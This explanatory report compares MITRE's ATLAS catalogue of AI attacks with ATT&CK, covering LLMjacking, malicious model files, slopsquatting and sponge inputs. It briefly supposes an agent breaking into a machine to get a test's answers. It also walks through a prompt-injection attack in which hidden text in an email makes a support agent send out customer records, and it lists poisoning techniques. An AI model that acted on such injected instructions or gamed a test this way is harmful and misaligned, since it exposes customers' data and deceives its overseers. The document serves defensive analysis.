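# How much of AI attack behaviour is new, and how much has a conventional cybersecurity analogue

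## How attack techniques are named and catalogued

Many cybersecurity professionals describe attacks using a common set of terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, built ATT&CK for conventional systems such as office networks, cloud services and phones. In 2020 it started a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI.

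If an attack on an AI system is an old attack with a new target, a security team can reuse the alarms, settings and routines it already has; otherwise, somebody has to invent a defence. The same applies when criminals use AI to break into ordinary computers, and when AI systems break into them without being asked. How much of this behaviour is new depends largely on what counts as a technique, which MITRE defines fairly exactly.

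### One break-in, step by step

An ordinary intrusion might begin with an email that seems to come from an employee's IT department and asks her to confirm her account. The link leads to a copy of the company's login page. She types her password, and the page sends it to the attacker. That evening he logs in with it, opens a shared folder, copies the contracts in it and sends them to his own server.

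MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting in. A technique is a general way of achieving that aim. A procedure is one attacker's specific use of a technique, with particular tools and targets. Many techniques divide into sub-techniques, which describe the behaviour more narrowly. Tactic IDs begin with TA and technique IDs begin with T. A sub-technique's ID adds a point and three digits to the technique's ID.

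| What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The email led to a fake login page | Reconnaissance (TA0043) | Phishing for Information: Spearphishing Link (T1598.003) |
| The attacker logged in with the password | Initial Access (TA0001) | Valid Accounts (T1078) |
| He gathered the contracts | Collection (TA0009) | Depends on where the files were |
| He sent them to his own server | Exfiltration (TA0010) | Depends on the route they took |

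The first row counts the email as reconnaissance, though most people would call it the start of the break-in. MITRE has two entries for phishing. *Phishing* (2020), number T1566, comes under Initial Access and covers messages that get the attacker into the victim's system, typically by running malicious code there. The reconnaissance entry, *Phishing for Information* (2020), covers messages that try to get data out of the victim, such as a password. The two emails might look the same to the person who opens them, but MITRE separates them by what the attacker wants.

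The technique in the second row involves no software failure, since the attacker logs in with the correct password and the login page works as intended. A stolen account can serve several aims, so MITRE's *Valid Accounts* lists the technique under several tactics, including getting in, staying in and gaining higher privileges.

The catalogue lists procedures as examples under each technique. The section on links in MITRE's *Phishing for Information* includes the group Silent Librarian, which sent emails leading to imitations of the target organisation's own login page, and Scattered Spider, which registered domains that mirrored corporate login portals. These procedures differ, but they are examples of the same technique, and the same advice applies to both: checking whether an email comes from the domain it claims, training staff, and using a password manager that fills in a password only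 at the genuine address.

Anyone who calls an attack "new" therefore needs to specify whether they mean a new procedure, technique or tactic. New procedures appear all the time, but new techniques are much rarer. Between the April and October releases described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks and cloud services grew from 222 techniques to 227 and from 475 sub-techniques to 479, while the number of tactics stayed at 15. Even a change in the tactics need not mean that attackers have found a new aim. When the April release split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, MITRE was reorganising its categories.

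### What ATT&CK is for and how an entry gets in

MITRE created ATT&CK for FMX, a research project it ran from 2010 on a closely monitored part of its own corporate network. One team played the attacker and another tried to detect it. MITRE assumed that a real intruder would get in eventually, so it wanted to improve detection after a break-in. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* that the teams came to need a list of what real attackers had done, both to write realistic attack scenarios and to measure how much of that behaviour the defenders detected. MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks only, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. It added Mac, Linux and mobile phones in 2017, cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020.

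People still use ATT&CK for purposes close to its original one. Defenders write detection rules for particular techniques and check which techniques they can't detect. Testers imitate a known group by working through the techniques recorded for it. Analysts cite technique numbers in their reports so that readers at other companies know which behaviour they mean. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, describe analysts, threat hunters and incident responders using ATT&CK's terms to talk to one another.

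Strom and colleagues warn against using the catalogue as a checklist. They give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. It belongs in the catalogue because intruders run it to find out where they are on a network, but support staff also run it every day. An alert for every use would give analysts too many false alarms to review. They also advise against identifying an attacker from techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones.

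Most of the evidence for an entry comes from public reports of real incidents. MITRE also accepts published work by red teams, the specialists whom organisations hire to attack them as an exercise, because criminals tend to adopt such work quickly. The editors then decide whether a behaviour needs its own entry or belongs in an existing one. They consider what it achieves, how the attacker performs it, and whether defenders would need a different way to detect or stop it. A behaviour normally goes into an existing entry unless there is a conceptual difference in how it works or how one defends against it.

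Strom and colleagues use two cases to show how they decide whether a technique gets its own entry. In process injection, an attacker loads malicious code into a legitimate program that is already running, so that the code's activity appears to come from a trusted program. Many groups use it, in several variants, and detecting it requires monitoring programs as they run, so it has its own entry. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a badly built web form, and the database behind the site executes them. This is among the best-known attacks on the web, but it has no entry of its own. Strom and colleagues reason that it is one of several ways to exploit faulty internet-facing software, and that its many variants call for much the same detection and the same careful programming. They therefore include it as a detail under Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190).

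This limits ATT&CK's use as a measure of novelty. The number of entries depends partly on editorial judgement, so a famous attack can lack an entry under its own name even though the catalogue covers the behaviour involved. Absence from the catalogue is also weak evidence that something is new because, as the same authors point out, victims never publicly report the great majority of the incidents they discover.

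### Behaviours, flaws and kinds of flaw

People outside the field often confuse ATT&CK with two other lists. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual flaws in specific products. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the recurring design and programming mistakes that those flaws are instances of. ATT&CK lists the techniques attackers use, some of which, such as logging in with a stolen password, don't require a flaw.

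CVE-2022-41128, for example, is a flaw in the part of Windows that runs scripts. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs, links it to the technique Phishing (T1566). In the attack it describes, an attacker sends a specially prepared Office document that fetches a web page, and an old Internet Explorer component in Windows processes the page and runs the attacker's code. Microsoft can fix that component, and updated machines then no longer have the flaw described in the CVE entry. Attackers can still use the phishing technique, however, by sending a document that exploits a different flaw.

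Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK in the middle of a scale from general to detailed descriptions of attacks. Broad outlines of an attack's phases, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, are too general to show a defender what to look for. Databases of individual exploits and malicious programs are detailed but include little about when or why an attacker would use each one.

### ATLAS, the catalogue for AI

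In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in a large set of examples, called its training data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A language model has learned from text, and it continues or answers the text it receives, called the prompt. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. A tool is other software that a language model can operate, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can take actions as well as write.

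MITRE and Microsoft launched the first version of the AI catalogue in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (ML stands for machine learning, in which models learn from examples). MITRE later renamed it ATLAS, for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Much of the early material concerned models that classify things such as images or files. The two organisations extended it to cover language models in November 2023 (MITRE, 2023).

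MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK and means the two to complement each other. ATLAS uses the same format of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, with IDs that begin with AML. Its standard of evidence is slightly different. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), ATLAS draws on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups as well as observations of real attacks, so it can include an attack before any criminal has tried it. This is sensible in a field with few public incidents, and each technique has a maturity label (Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized) that shows how far it has progressed.

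The current data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which MITRE last revised in 2026, has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them have an ATT&CK reference, a field that names the corresponding ATT&CK entry. They are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. (Defense Evasion is still a single tactic here, although MITRE has since split it in ATT&CK.)

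The two without a reference are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging:

- AI Model Access covers an attacker's attempts to reach the model itself. He may know its internals completely, or he may only be able to send it questions through a public product. Access to the physical place where a system collects its data also counts, so a person who can put an object in front of a camera has some access to the model behind it.
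- AI Attack Staging covers the preparation of an attack on a particular model. An attacker might tamper with what the model learns, or craft an input that it will misjudge. He might also train a stand-in model to practise on. He can do some of this on his own machines, where the defender has no chance of seeing it, and MITRE notes that such techniques are hard to counter for that reason.

Shared tactics are unsurprising, because someone who attacks an AI system also has to get in and usually wants to take something out. Techniques are a better test of what is new, and some of them also match closely. The ATLAS version of MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (AML.T0012) covers the stolen-password step from the break-in above and adds API keys, the codes a program uses to access another company's AI service. It would take a proper count to establish how many techniques match this closely, and people disagree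 about whether AI needs a separate catalogue at all.

### Three things that "AI threat" can mean

The phrase covers at least three situations, and the share of new behaviour need not be the same in each.

In the first, somebody attacks an AI system. This is the territory of ATLAS. One of its case studies concerns fraud against a facial recognition system that a foreign tax authority used, with losses of more than $77 million by MITRE's account. The 2023 announcement describes three smaller cases, all of them discoveries or demonstrations by users and researchers:

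- In the first, a malicious website could take control of a ChatGPT session through a plugin and extract the history of the conversation.
- In PoisonGPT, researchers altered an existing language model so that it returned false facts, then uploaded it to the largest public site for sharing models.
- MathGPT, a service that answered mathematical questions with a language model, could be manipulated through the text users typed into it, and an attacker could obtain the key with which the service paid for its model.

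The last of these ends in a stolen credential, which any security team would recognise. What is unfamiliar is how the attacker gets it.

In the second, people use AI to attack something else, often a conventional network with no AI of its own. ATT&CK is the natural place to catalogue these attacks. According to MITRE, its October 2026 release added techniques that involve AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The question for these attacks is whether the attackers do anything that people without AI didn't do before, or do the same things faster and in greater numbers.

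The third is harmful action by an AI agent that nobody told to attack. Suppose a company gives an agent a test to pass, and the agent breaks into the computer that holds the answers. An investigator could still give each step a technique number, because logging in with a stolen password is T1078 whoever does it. The rest of ATT&CK fits less well, because Strom and colleagues define its subject as the behaviour of external adversaries, and a tactic is by definition an adversary's goal. Here the company started the agent itself, for a legitimate purpose, so it isn't obvious whose goal the investigator should record.

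## What makes a conventional technique an analogue of an AI one

It is easy to call an AI attack "just phishing" or "just denial of service", because any two attacks have something in common. A security team needs to know whether they have enough in common for its existing defences to work. Three questions help to settle that:

1. Does the attacker have the same aim?
2. Does he rely on the same kind of flaw?
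3. Does the same defence work?

A conventional technique is a full analogue of an AI technique if the two have the same aim and exploit the same kind of flaw, and the standard defence against the conventional technique also works against the AI one. It is a partial analogue if the aim and the kind of flaw match but the defence doesn't work. An AI technique has no analogue if no conventional technique shares more than its aim. If the flaw matches but the aim doesn't, it is worth searching for a closer analogue, because attackers often use one flaw for several aims and ATT&CK may list the behaviour under another tactic.

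"Flaw" here includes features that work as designed but that an attacker can rely on, such as a login page that accepts the correct password from anyone who types it. "Defence" means only a measure that works against the particular flaw. Keeping logs doesn't count, because it helps against almost everything and so can't distinguish one technique from another.

The three questions are a shorter version of MITRE's criteria for separating entries in ATT&CK. The full list, from Strom and colleagues, also covers who uses a technique and what it requires. The requirements help to show which flaw the attacker relies on. The three questions leave out who uses a technique, because a technique doesn't become new when another group adopts it.

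### Why the level of description matters

Suppose an attacker hides a command in a model file, uploads the file to a public site and waits for a researcher to open it. The tactic is Execution, an aim as old as malicious software. The procedure is new, because nobody has used this exact command, file and site together before. Neither fact helps the researcher much. The technique is more useful to her, because it relies on a file format that can run commands when somebody opens the file, and she can work out from that what to change.

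Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics have an ATT&CK reference, so almost every attack on AI looks familiar at the level of tactics, but almost none does at the level of procedures. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts of an attack and still disagree about whether it is new. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, notes on the Shostack + Friends Blog that whether something "has not happened" depends on the level of abstraction. People have tampered with systems before, though perhaps not with that particular system.

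Techniques are the most useful level for comparison, but some are defined more broadly than others. According to an article published by the security company Tripwire when ATT&CK had 244 techniques, some were much more general than others, and some fell within the scope of others. MITRE has since added sub-techniques, which helps, but anyone can still make an attack look old by describing it broadly enough. For instance, "abusing trust in a name" covers both a fake login page and a fake software package.

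Comparing defences as well as attacks limits how broad the shared description can be. A description that covers two attacks needing different defences is too broad for a defender. MITRE chose a middle level of detail for a similar reason.

The best objection to giving defences this much weight is that AI security is young. Conventional security has had decades to develop its methods, so an AI defence may be missing because the field is new rather than because the attack is unusual. On this view, many partial analogues will become full ones once engineers develop the missing defences.

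A new defence built specially for AI might make an attack manageable, but it wouldn't change the answer to the third question, which asks whether the conventional defence works. The attack would still have needed something new. The reason the conventional defence fails also matters. If people haven't installed it, the analogue is still full, but if it depends on something that AI systems lack, waiting is unlikely to help. When nobody has seriously tried to adapt the old defence, nobody may yet be able to tell whether it would work, and the verdict then has to be provisional. That seems acceptable, since a team protecting a system now can only use defences that already exist.

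### Stolen credentials and somebody else's AI bill

In mid-2024 the cloud security company Sysdig reported an attack it called LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model). The name is modelled on cryptojacking, in which an intruder mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In LLMjacking, the intruder uses victims' AI services, and the victims pay for the use.

The attackers got in through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites. They stole cloud credentials and used them to enter the victim's cloud account. They had a script that could check credentials against ten AI services. On Amazon's service, they asked a model for an answer with a maximum length of −1 tokens (a token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one). The request was bound to fail, but an "invalid value" error meant that the account could use the model, while "access denied" would have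 meant that its access was restricted. They also checked whether the account was recording prompts. Sysdig found evidence of a proxy, a relay server that would let the attackers sell access to the models without revealing the stolen credentials to customers.

Sysdig estimated the possible cost from Amazon's limits and prices for Claude 2, a model made by Anthropic. It assumed 500,000 tokens a minute, an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and use in four regions at once:

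500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

This is a worst case rather than anyone's actual bill, and it comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

LLMjacking shares its aim and the flaw it exploits with older attacks. The attacker uses a service at the victim's expense, and the cloud provider accepts valid credentials from whoever holds them. MITRE evidently agrees, since its *Resource Hijacking* (2024) names LLMjacking as an example of Cloud Service Hijacking (T1496.004), alongside sending spam through a victim's email service. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking* also finds that attackers typically behave the same way whichever service they target.

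MITRE's entry warns that preventive controls can't easily stop this technique because it abuses normal features. Once an attacker holds a credential with the right permissions, his requests look much like the owner's. A company can still make such credentials harder to steal and less powerful. Sysdig recommends fixing known flaws, keeping credentials out of readable files, and giving each account only the permissions it needs, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1496.004 Cloud Service Hijacking* lists authorisation controls as a mitigation. These limits and defences apply equally to a hijacked email service, so LLMjacking has a full analogue. The request for −1 tokens is a new procedure, but Sysdig could write a detection rule for it using ordinary cloud logs.

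### Malicious code in a model file

A trained model consists largely of numbers, which developers save in a file to share the model. Many use pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and the program that opens the file carries them out. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a command of his own as soon as the victim loads the model.

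*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) tested how widespread the problem was on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The researchers tried to exploit 10,528 models that used unsafe formats and succeeded with 10,096 (96%). Most failures came from missing software or trouble loading the file. Although an attacker could weaponize almost all of the tested models, the study found only 14 models that already ran a malicious payload.

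Unsafe deserialisation predates AI. It occurs when a program rebuilds data from an untrusted file and runs an attacker's code in the process. *PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a safer way to load pickled AI models, cites earlier work on similar attacks against PHP, a language for websites. Attacks in both settings have the same aim and exploit the same flaw.

The most reliable conventional defence is a file format that can hold data but not commands, and it works for models too. Developers have been moving to one called safetensors, which stores a model's numbers without any code. Scanning files for dangerous instructions also carries over to models, with the same weakness it has in conventional security. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that Hugging Face's scanner relies on lists of permitted and forbidden patterns, which are never complete. The 2024 study found that the site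 had flagged only 38% of the model files that used unsafe formats.

Malicious model files therefore have a full analogue. Many people remain exposed to them, but that is because not all developers have adopted the existing defence, the safetensors file format. Safetensors keeps an attacker's commands out of the file, but a model that learned bad behaviour from poisoned training data would still load from it normally.

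### Package names that models invent

Programmers routinely install packages, ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package under an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to type it by mistake.

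Slopsquatting exploits a different mistake, which is that language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the package names it invents, and register malicious packages under them. A developer who later installs one of these packages on the model's recommendation installs the attacker's code. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025), Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the attack in 2023, and the name came out of a conversation between Nesbitt and Seth Larson in April 2025.

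Lanyado also tested whether anyone would install such a package. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado uploaded a harmless one as "huggingface-cli", a name that models repeatedly hallucinated, and that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads may have come from automated systems that copy whatever appears in a registry, so the number of misled developers is unknown.

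The main baseline comes from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, who generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, against 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked the names against the live registries:

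| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Invented names, as a share of all package mentions | 3.6–5.0%, depending on the model |
| Answers with at least one invented name | 2.2–3.4%, depending on the model |
| Names that all five models invented | 104 |
| Invented names that somebody registered within about six months | 25 of 2,282 |
| Suggested names that had previously hosted malware | At least 23 |

These numbers are lower than in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, which counted some correct code as errors. The weakness seems persistent, but few attackers seem to have exploited it so far. At least one of the 25 registrations contained malware, but researchers and defenders also reserve names, and Churilov didn't inspect most of the packages.

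Studies disagree somewhat about how useful the invented names are to an attacker. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models invent fewer packages and tend to make one-off mistakes, which would leave an attacker with many names that nobody sees again. Churilov's 104 shared names suggest more of an opportunity, since one registration could reach users of several AI companies. *WildCode Revisited* took its prompts from real conversations, while a language model wrote about half of Churilov's, and these model-written prompts produced more invented names than questions from a programmers' forum did. Both findings could be right if a small set of names recurs among many one-offs.

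Slopsquatting has the same aim as typosquatting and exploits the same kind of flaw: a registry gives a name to whoever claims it first, and the developer's computer installs whatever package has that name. The usual defences against typosquatting work only partly against slopsquatting. A check for names suspiciously close to those of real packages would miss almost half of the 104 shared names, because only 54 were a single edit away from a registered package. The registries' existing rules also help. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of more than 100 names, its security team replied that an outsider could register only 41 of them.

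A simpler check is whether the package exists, but this stops working once the attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A company that only allows packages from an approved list would be safe from both attacks, but many developers don't work under such a rule.

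This makes typosquatting a partial analogue. The case also illustrates the "young field" objection, because researchers are already building defences into the models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that letting models look up relevant information before answering cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that monitors a model as it writes to prevent invented names altogether. If these methods succeed, slopsquatting may become rare, but they do not address typosquatting.

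### Inputs that make a model work too hard

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its users, often by flooding it with requests. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sponge Examples* that a few carefully chosen inputs can badly slow an AI model. They called these inputs sponges because they soak up energy and time.

The attack works because two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. One reason is the way models divide text into tokens. The researchers give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which has 16 letters and becomes 4 tokens. With one typing error it becomes 7, and the string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", also 16 characters long, becomes 16. Strange input can lead to longer output too, and a translation model runs again for each token it writes. For the main loop of such a model, they give the cost as

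O(*l*<sub>in</sub> × *e*<sub>in</sub> × *l*<sub>out</sub> × *e*<sub>out</sub>)

where *l* is the number of tokens in the input or output, and *e* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The cost grows with the product of these four quantities, so doubling the number of tokens on both sides roughly quadruples the work.

A second reason is the hardware. Many of the numbers inside a running model are zero, and some chips save energy by skipping them. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving.

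An attacker who knows the model's internals can calculate which changes to an input will make the model use more energy or time. Such inputs are called sponges. An attacker who doesn't know the internals can start with random inputs, measure how long each takes, and repeatedly vary and combine the slowest. On language models, sponges often increased energy use and response time by a factor of 30. With a 50-character input, the researchers raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on models that process images was weaker. The researchers assumed that the service didn't limit how many requests a user could send.

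The algorithmic-complexity attack is a closer comparison than flooding, because a limit on the number of requests may not stop an attacker who needs only a few. In this attack, a short input triggers the slowest behaviour of an ordinary program, such as a text search that takes minutes instead of milliseconds. Both it and the AI attack have the same aim, and both exploit a system designed for the average case by giving it the worst one. The conventional defence is to cap the amount of work per request, and Shumailov and colleagues propose a similar limit, based on worst-case performance, for at least some models. AI companies already have limits of this sort. In the LLMjacking case, Amazon's service rejected requests that set a maximum answer length outside a fixed range, and it capped the number of tokens a customer could process per minute.

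Sponge examples thus have a full analogue, but a variant called sponge poisoning has only a partial one because it is harder to defend against. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that an attacker who controls part of a model's training can make it slow on every input. A limit per request does little against this, because it would also cut off ordinary users. They also found that repairing the model may be too expensive for most users.

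*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends these attacks to spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It is less clear how much these attacks matter outside the laboratory, because many of those described in *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, require full knowledge of the model and work only against a specific design.

### Three kinds of novelty

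When people call an attack new, they may mean quite different things:

- The mechanism is new, because the attack relies on a kind of flaw that conventional systems don't have. Adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model misjudges them, are a common candidate.
- The mechanism is old and the target is new. LLMjacking, malicious model files and most sponge examples belong here.
- The mechanism and target are both old, but the attacker works faster or on a larger scale, for instance by having a language model write thousands of phishing emails.

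Slopsquatting combines an old mechanism with a new source of error. The attacker registers a name that somebody will install by mistake, as in typosquatting, but the mistake comes from a model instead of a person's typing. A model can repeat the same wrong name to many people, which gives the attacker an advantage of scale over a typosquatter, who depends on individuals' scattered typing errors. Finding the names is also cheap. Churilov estimates that a search as large as his would cost about $1,160.

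The distinction matters because each case needs a different defence. A new mechanism may require research before anyone can defend against it. When an old mechanism is used on a new target, a company mostly has to notice that it owns the target and extend its existing controls to it, for example by treating a model file as software rather than harmless data. An increase in speed or scale requires more capacity and faster responses.

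Scale can also change the answer to the third question. A company that has an analyst check every suspicious login can cope with ten a day but not with ten thousand. The attackers' method would be the same, but the defence would fail at the higher volume, so a full analogue would become a partial one.

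## How much of MITRE's AI catalogue overlaps with its conventional one

The simplest way to estimate how much of the AI catalogue is familiar is to count the entries that have an ATT&CK reference. The totals below are this report's own count, based on release 2026.07 of the ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026), which still seemed to be the latest release in October 2026.

| ATLAS entries | Total | With an ATT&CK reference | Share |
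|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Techniques | 101 | 28 | 28% |
| Sub-techniques | 77 | 9 | 12% |
| Techniques and sub-techniques together | 178 | 37 | 21% |

Although 73 of the 101 techniques (72%) have no reference, the share of AI attack techniques that are new is probably much lower. Some of the 73 have close conventional analogues that MITRE hasn't recorded, and ATLAS omits most of the ordinary techniques that also work against AI systems.

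The figure for sub-techniques is low largely because MITRE often records a reference for a technique but not for the narrower entries under it. For example, Phishing has a reference, but its sub-technique Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, which covers fake calls and videos of a trusted person, doesn't. At least ten sub-techniques lack a reference that their parent technique has. Adding those ten would raise the number of sub-techniques with a reference from 9 to 19 of 77 (25%), close to the share for techniques.

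Each entry also has tags for the platforms it applies to. Three of the tags cover kinds of AI: Predictive (models that classify or forecast), Generative (models that produce text or images) and Agentic (AI agents). The fourth, Enterprise, seems to mean ordinary company systems. All 28 techniques with a reference have the Enterprise tag, while another 63 have only AI tags.

Such a clean split probably reflects MITRE's editing as much as the attacks themselves. MITRE seems to fill in the field when it brings an ATT&CK technique into ATLAS, usually under the same name, as with Valid Accounts, Phishing and Process Discovery. It seems to leave the field blank when it writes an entry specifically for AI, even if ATT&CK has something similar.

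### Old techniques without a reference

Some of the analogues identified in the previous section are missing from the ATT&CK reference field. Malicious model files and sponge examples both have full analogues, but the ATLAS entries that cover them, the sub-technique Embed Malware and Resource-Intensive Queries respectively, have no ATT&CK reference. Slopsquatting has a partial analogue, and its entry, Publish Hallucinated Entities, has no reference either. LLMjacking is the only one of the four attacks with an obvious link to ATT&CK, because the attacker logs in with stolen credentials and the Valid Accounts entry has a reference.

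The plainest omissions are User Execution and Stage Capabilities, since ATT&CK has techniques with exactly those names. In User Execution, an attacker relies on somebody opening a harmful file or link. In Stage Capabilities, he puts the tools he has prepared online, ready for use. Another eight techniques have a fairly clear counterpart under a different name:

| ATLAS technique without a reference | Closest match in ATT&CK |
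|---|---|
| User Execution | User Execution |
| Stage Capabilities | Stage Capabilities |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | Supply Chain Compromise |
| AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | Supply Chain Compromise |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | The Exfiltration tactic as a whole |
| Denial of AI Service | Endpoint Denial of Service |
| AI Service API | Web Service |
| AI Service Web Interface | Web Service |
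| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Unsecured Credentials |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Data Destruction |

These matches are judgements from names and descriptions, and MITRE might not accept all of them. Credentials from AI Agent Configuration is one of the stronger cases. It covers an attacker who finds passwords and API keys in an agent's settings files. MITRE notes that developers often put them there for convenience, although safer places to store them exist. Developers do the same with many ordinary programs. ATLAS has a second entry, Unsecured Credentials, for passwords left in readable files, and that entry does have a reference to the conventional catalogue.

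The AI Service API technique also has a conventional analogue. It covers attackers who hide commands to a compromised machine in an AI service's normal traffic. MITRE's example is SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API this way. Attackers were already hiding commands in traffic to other legitimate websites, which ATT&CK covers under Web Service.

At least one of the blanks may be deliberate. Exfiltration via Cyber Means covers the theft of AI files by any ordinary method, so no single ATT&CK technique corresponds to it, and its description refers to the whole Exfiltration tactic. The most debatable match is Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Intruders have long deleted victims' files, but this technique uses the victim's own AI agent to do it, and the method of gaining control of the agent may be new.

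If all ten matches are counted, 38 of the 101 techniques (38%) have a conventional counterpart. Some of the others aren't new either. For decades, intruders have used reverse shells, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and receives commands over that connection. ATLAS lists Reverse Shell without a reference to ATT&CK, apparently because ATT&CK has no separate entry for it.

A few techniques are hard to classify as old or new because they aren't quite attacks. AI-Enabled Product or Service covers the use of a product that contains a model, and AI Model Inference API Access covers legitimate access to a model through its API. An attacker may need either, but ordinary customers use them too. External Harms is a list of consequences, such as financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

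### Mistakes in the references

Some of the existing references are wrong or out of date. In Exploitation for Credential Access, an attacker uses a software flaw to steal passwords or keys. ATLAS gives its ATT&CK number as T1211, but that number belongs to *Exploitation for Defense Evasion*, which covers exploiting flaws to get past security measures, for example by disabling antivirus software. ATLAS also has an entry for that technique, with the correct number but an outdated name. MITRE has listed T1211 as Exploitation for Stealth since the April 2026 release split the Defense Evasion tactic.

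The ATT&CK number for AI Service Proxies, the ATLAS entry for businesses that resell access to AI models, is also doubtful. It is the number for Serverless, which covers renting cloud computing without managing a server. Both involve paying to use someone else's infrastructure, but a security team would look for different signs of each.

ATLAS's reference for Impersonation, T1656, seems to be out of date. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), ATT&CK now treats impersonation as a sub-technique of Social Engineering (T1684), a technique MITRE added in April.

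The editors have also treated similar entries differently:

- Pre-Print Repositories and Technical Blogs, two places where an attacker might read about a company's AI research, have a reference. Journals and Conference Proceedings, the third entry in the same group, doesn't.
- The description of Domains, which covers buying web addresses for an attack, contains a link to the matching ATT&CK page, but the reference field is blank.
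- Malicious Link has a reference to ATT&CK's User Execution, while its parent in ATLAS, which is also called User Execution, has none.

These mistakes barely affect the total, because ATT&CK does have an entry for exploiting software to steal credentials and another for impersonation. They matter more to a security team that uses the references to look up defences automatically, because for Exploitation for Credential Access the team would get advice about a different attack.

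### How prompt injection changes the count

How prompt injection is classified affects the share more than any of these corrections. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where a model will read them, so that the model follows them. ATLAS has an entry for the attack itself, LLM Prompt Injection, and many more for ways to prepare, hide, deliver and use it.

Suppose a company has an agent that reads incoming support emails and can send replies. An attacker writes an instruction telling the agent to send him customer records (LLM Prompt Crafting). He puts it in white text on a white background so staff won't notice it (LLM Prompt Obfuscation), and emails it to the support address (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application). The agent reads the email, follows the instruction (LLM Prompt Injection), and sends him the records (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation). He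 could also have told the agent to wait until the next customer wrote in (Delay Execution of LLM Instructions).

That makes five or six techniques for one email, none with a reference. ATT&CK, by contrast, includes SQL injection as a detail of a broader technique. A catalogue that divides its newest attacks more finely than its older ones will seem to contain a lot of novelty. The finer division may still help defenders, since a filter for hidden text and a limit on the agent's email tool stop the attack at different points.

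At least a dozen techniques without a reference involve planting instructions for a model, or can do so. Besides the five in the example that concern the instruction itself, they include:

- LLM Prompt Self-Replication, in which the model copies the attacker's text into its output, where other models may read it.
- Extract LLM System Prompt, which can use an injection to obtain the developer's own instructions to the model.
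- RAG Poisoning, in which the attacker plants a document in a collection that a model searches before it answers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)
- AI Agent Context Poisoning, which can leave instructions in an agent's memory for later sessions.
- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which puts false information or instructions in data that an agent reads through its tools.
- AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page tricks an agent into clicking a button or copying harmful code.
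- AI Agent, in which the attacker uses a victim's agent to receive and carry out his commands.

If prompt injection has a conventional analogue, most or all of these presumably have one too:

| Techniques counted as having a conventional counterpart | Number of 101 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Those with an ATT&CK reference | 28 | 28% |
| Plus the ten omissions | 38 | 38% |
| Plus the dozen that involve prompt injection | 50 | 50% |

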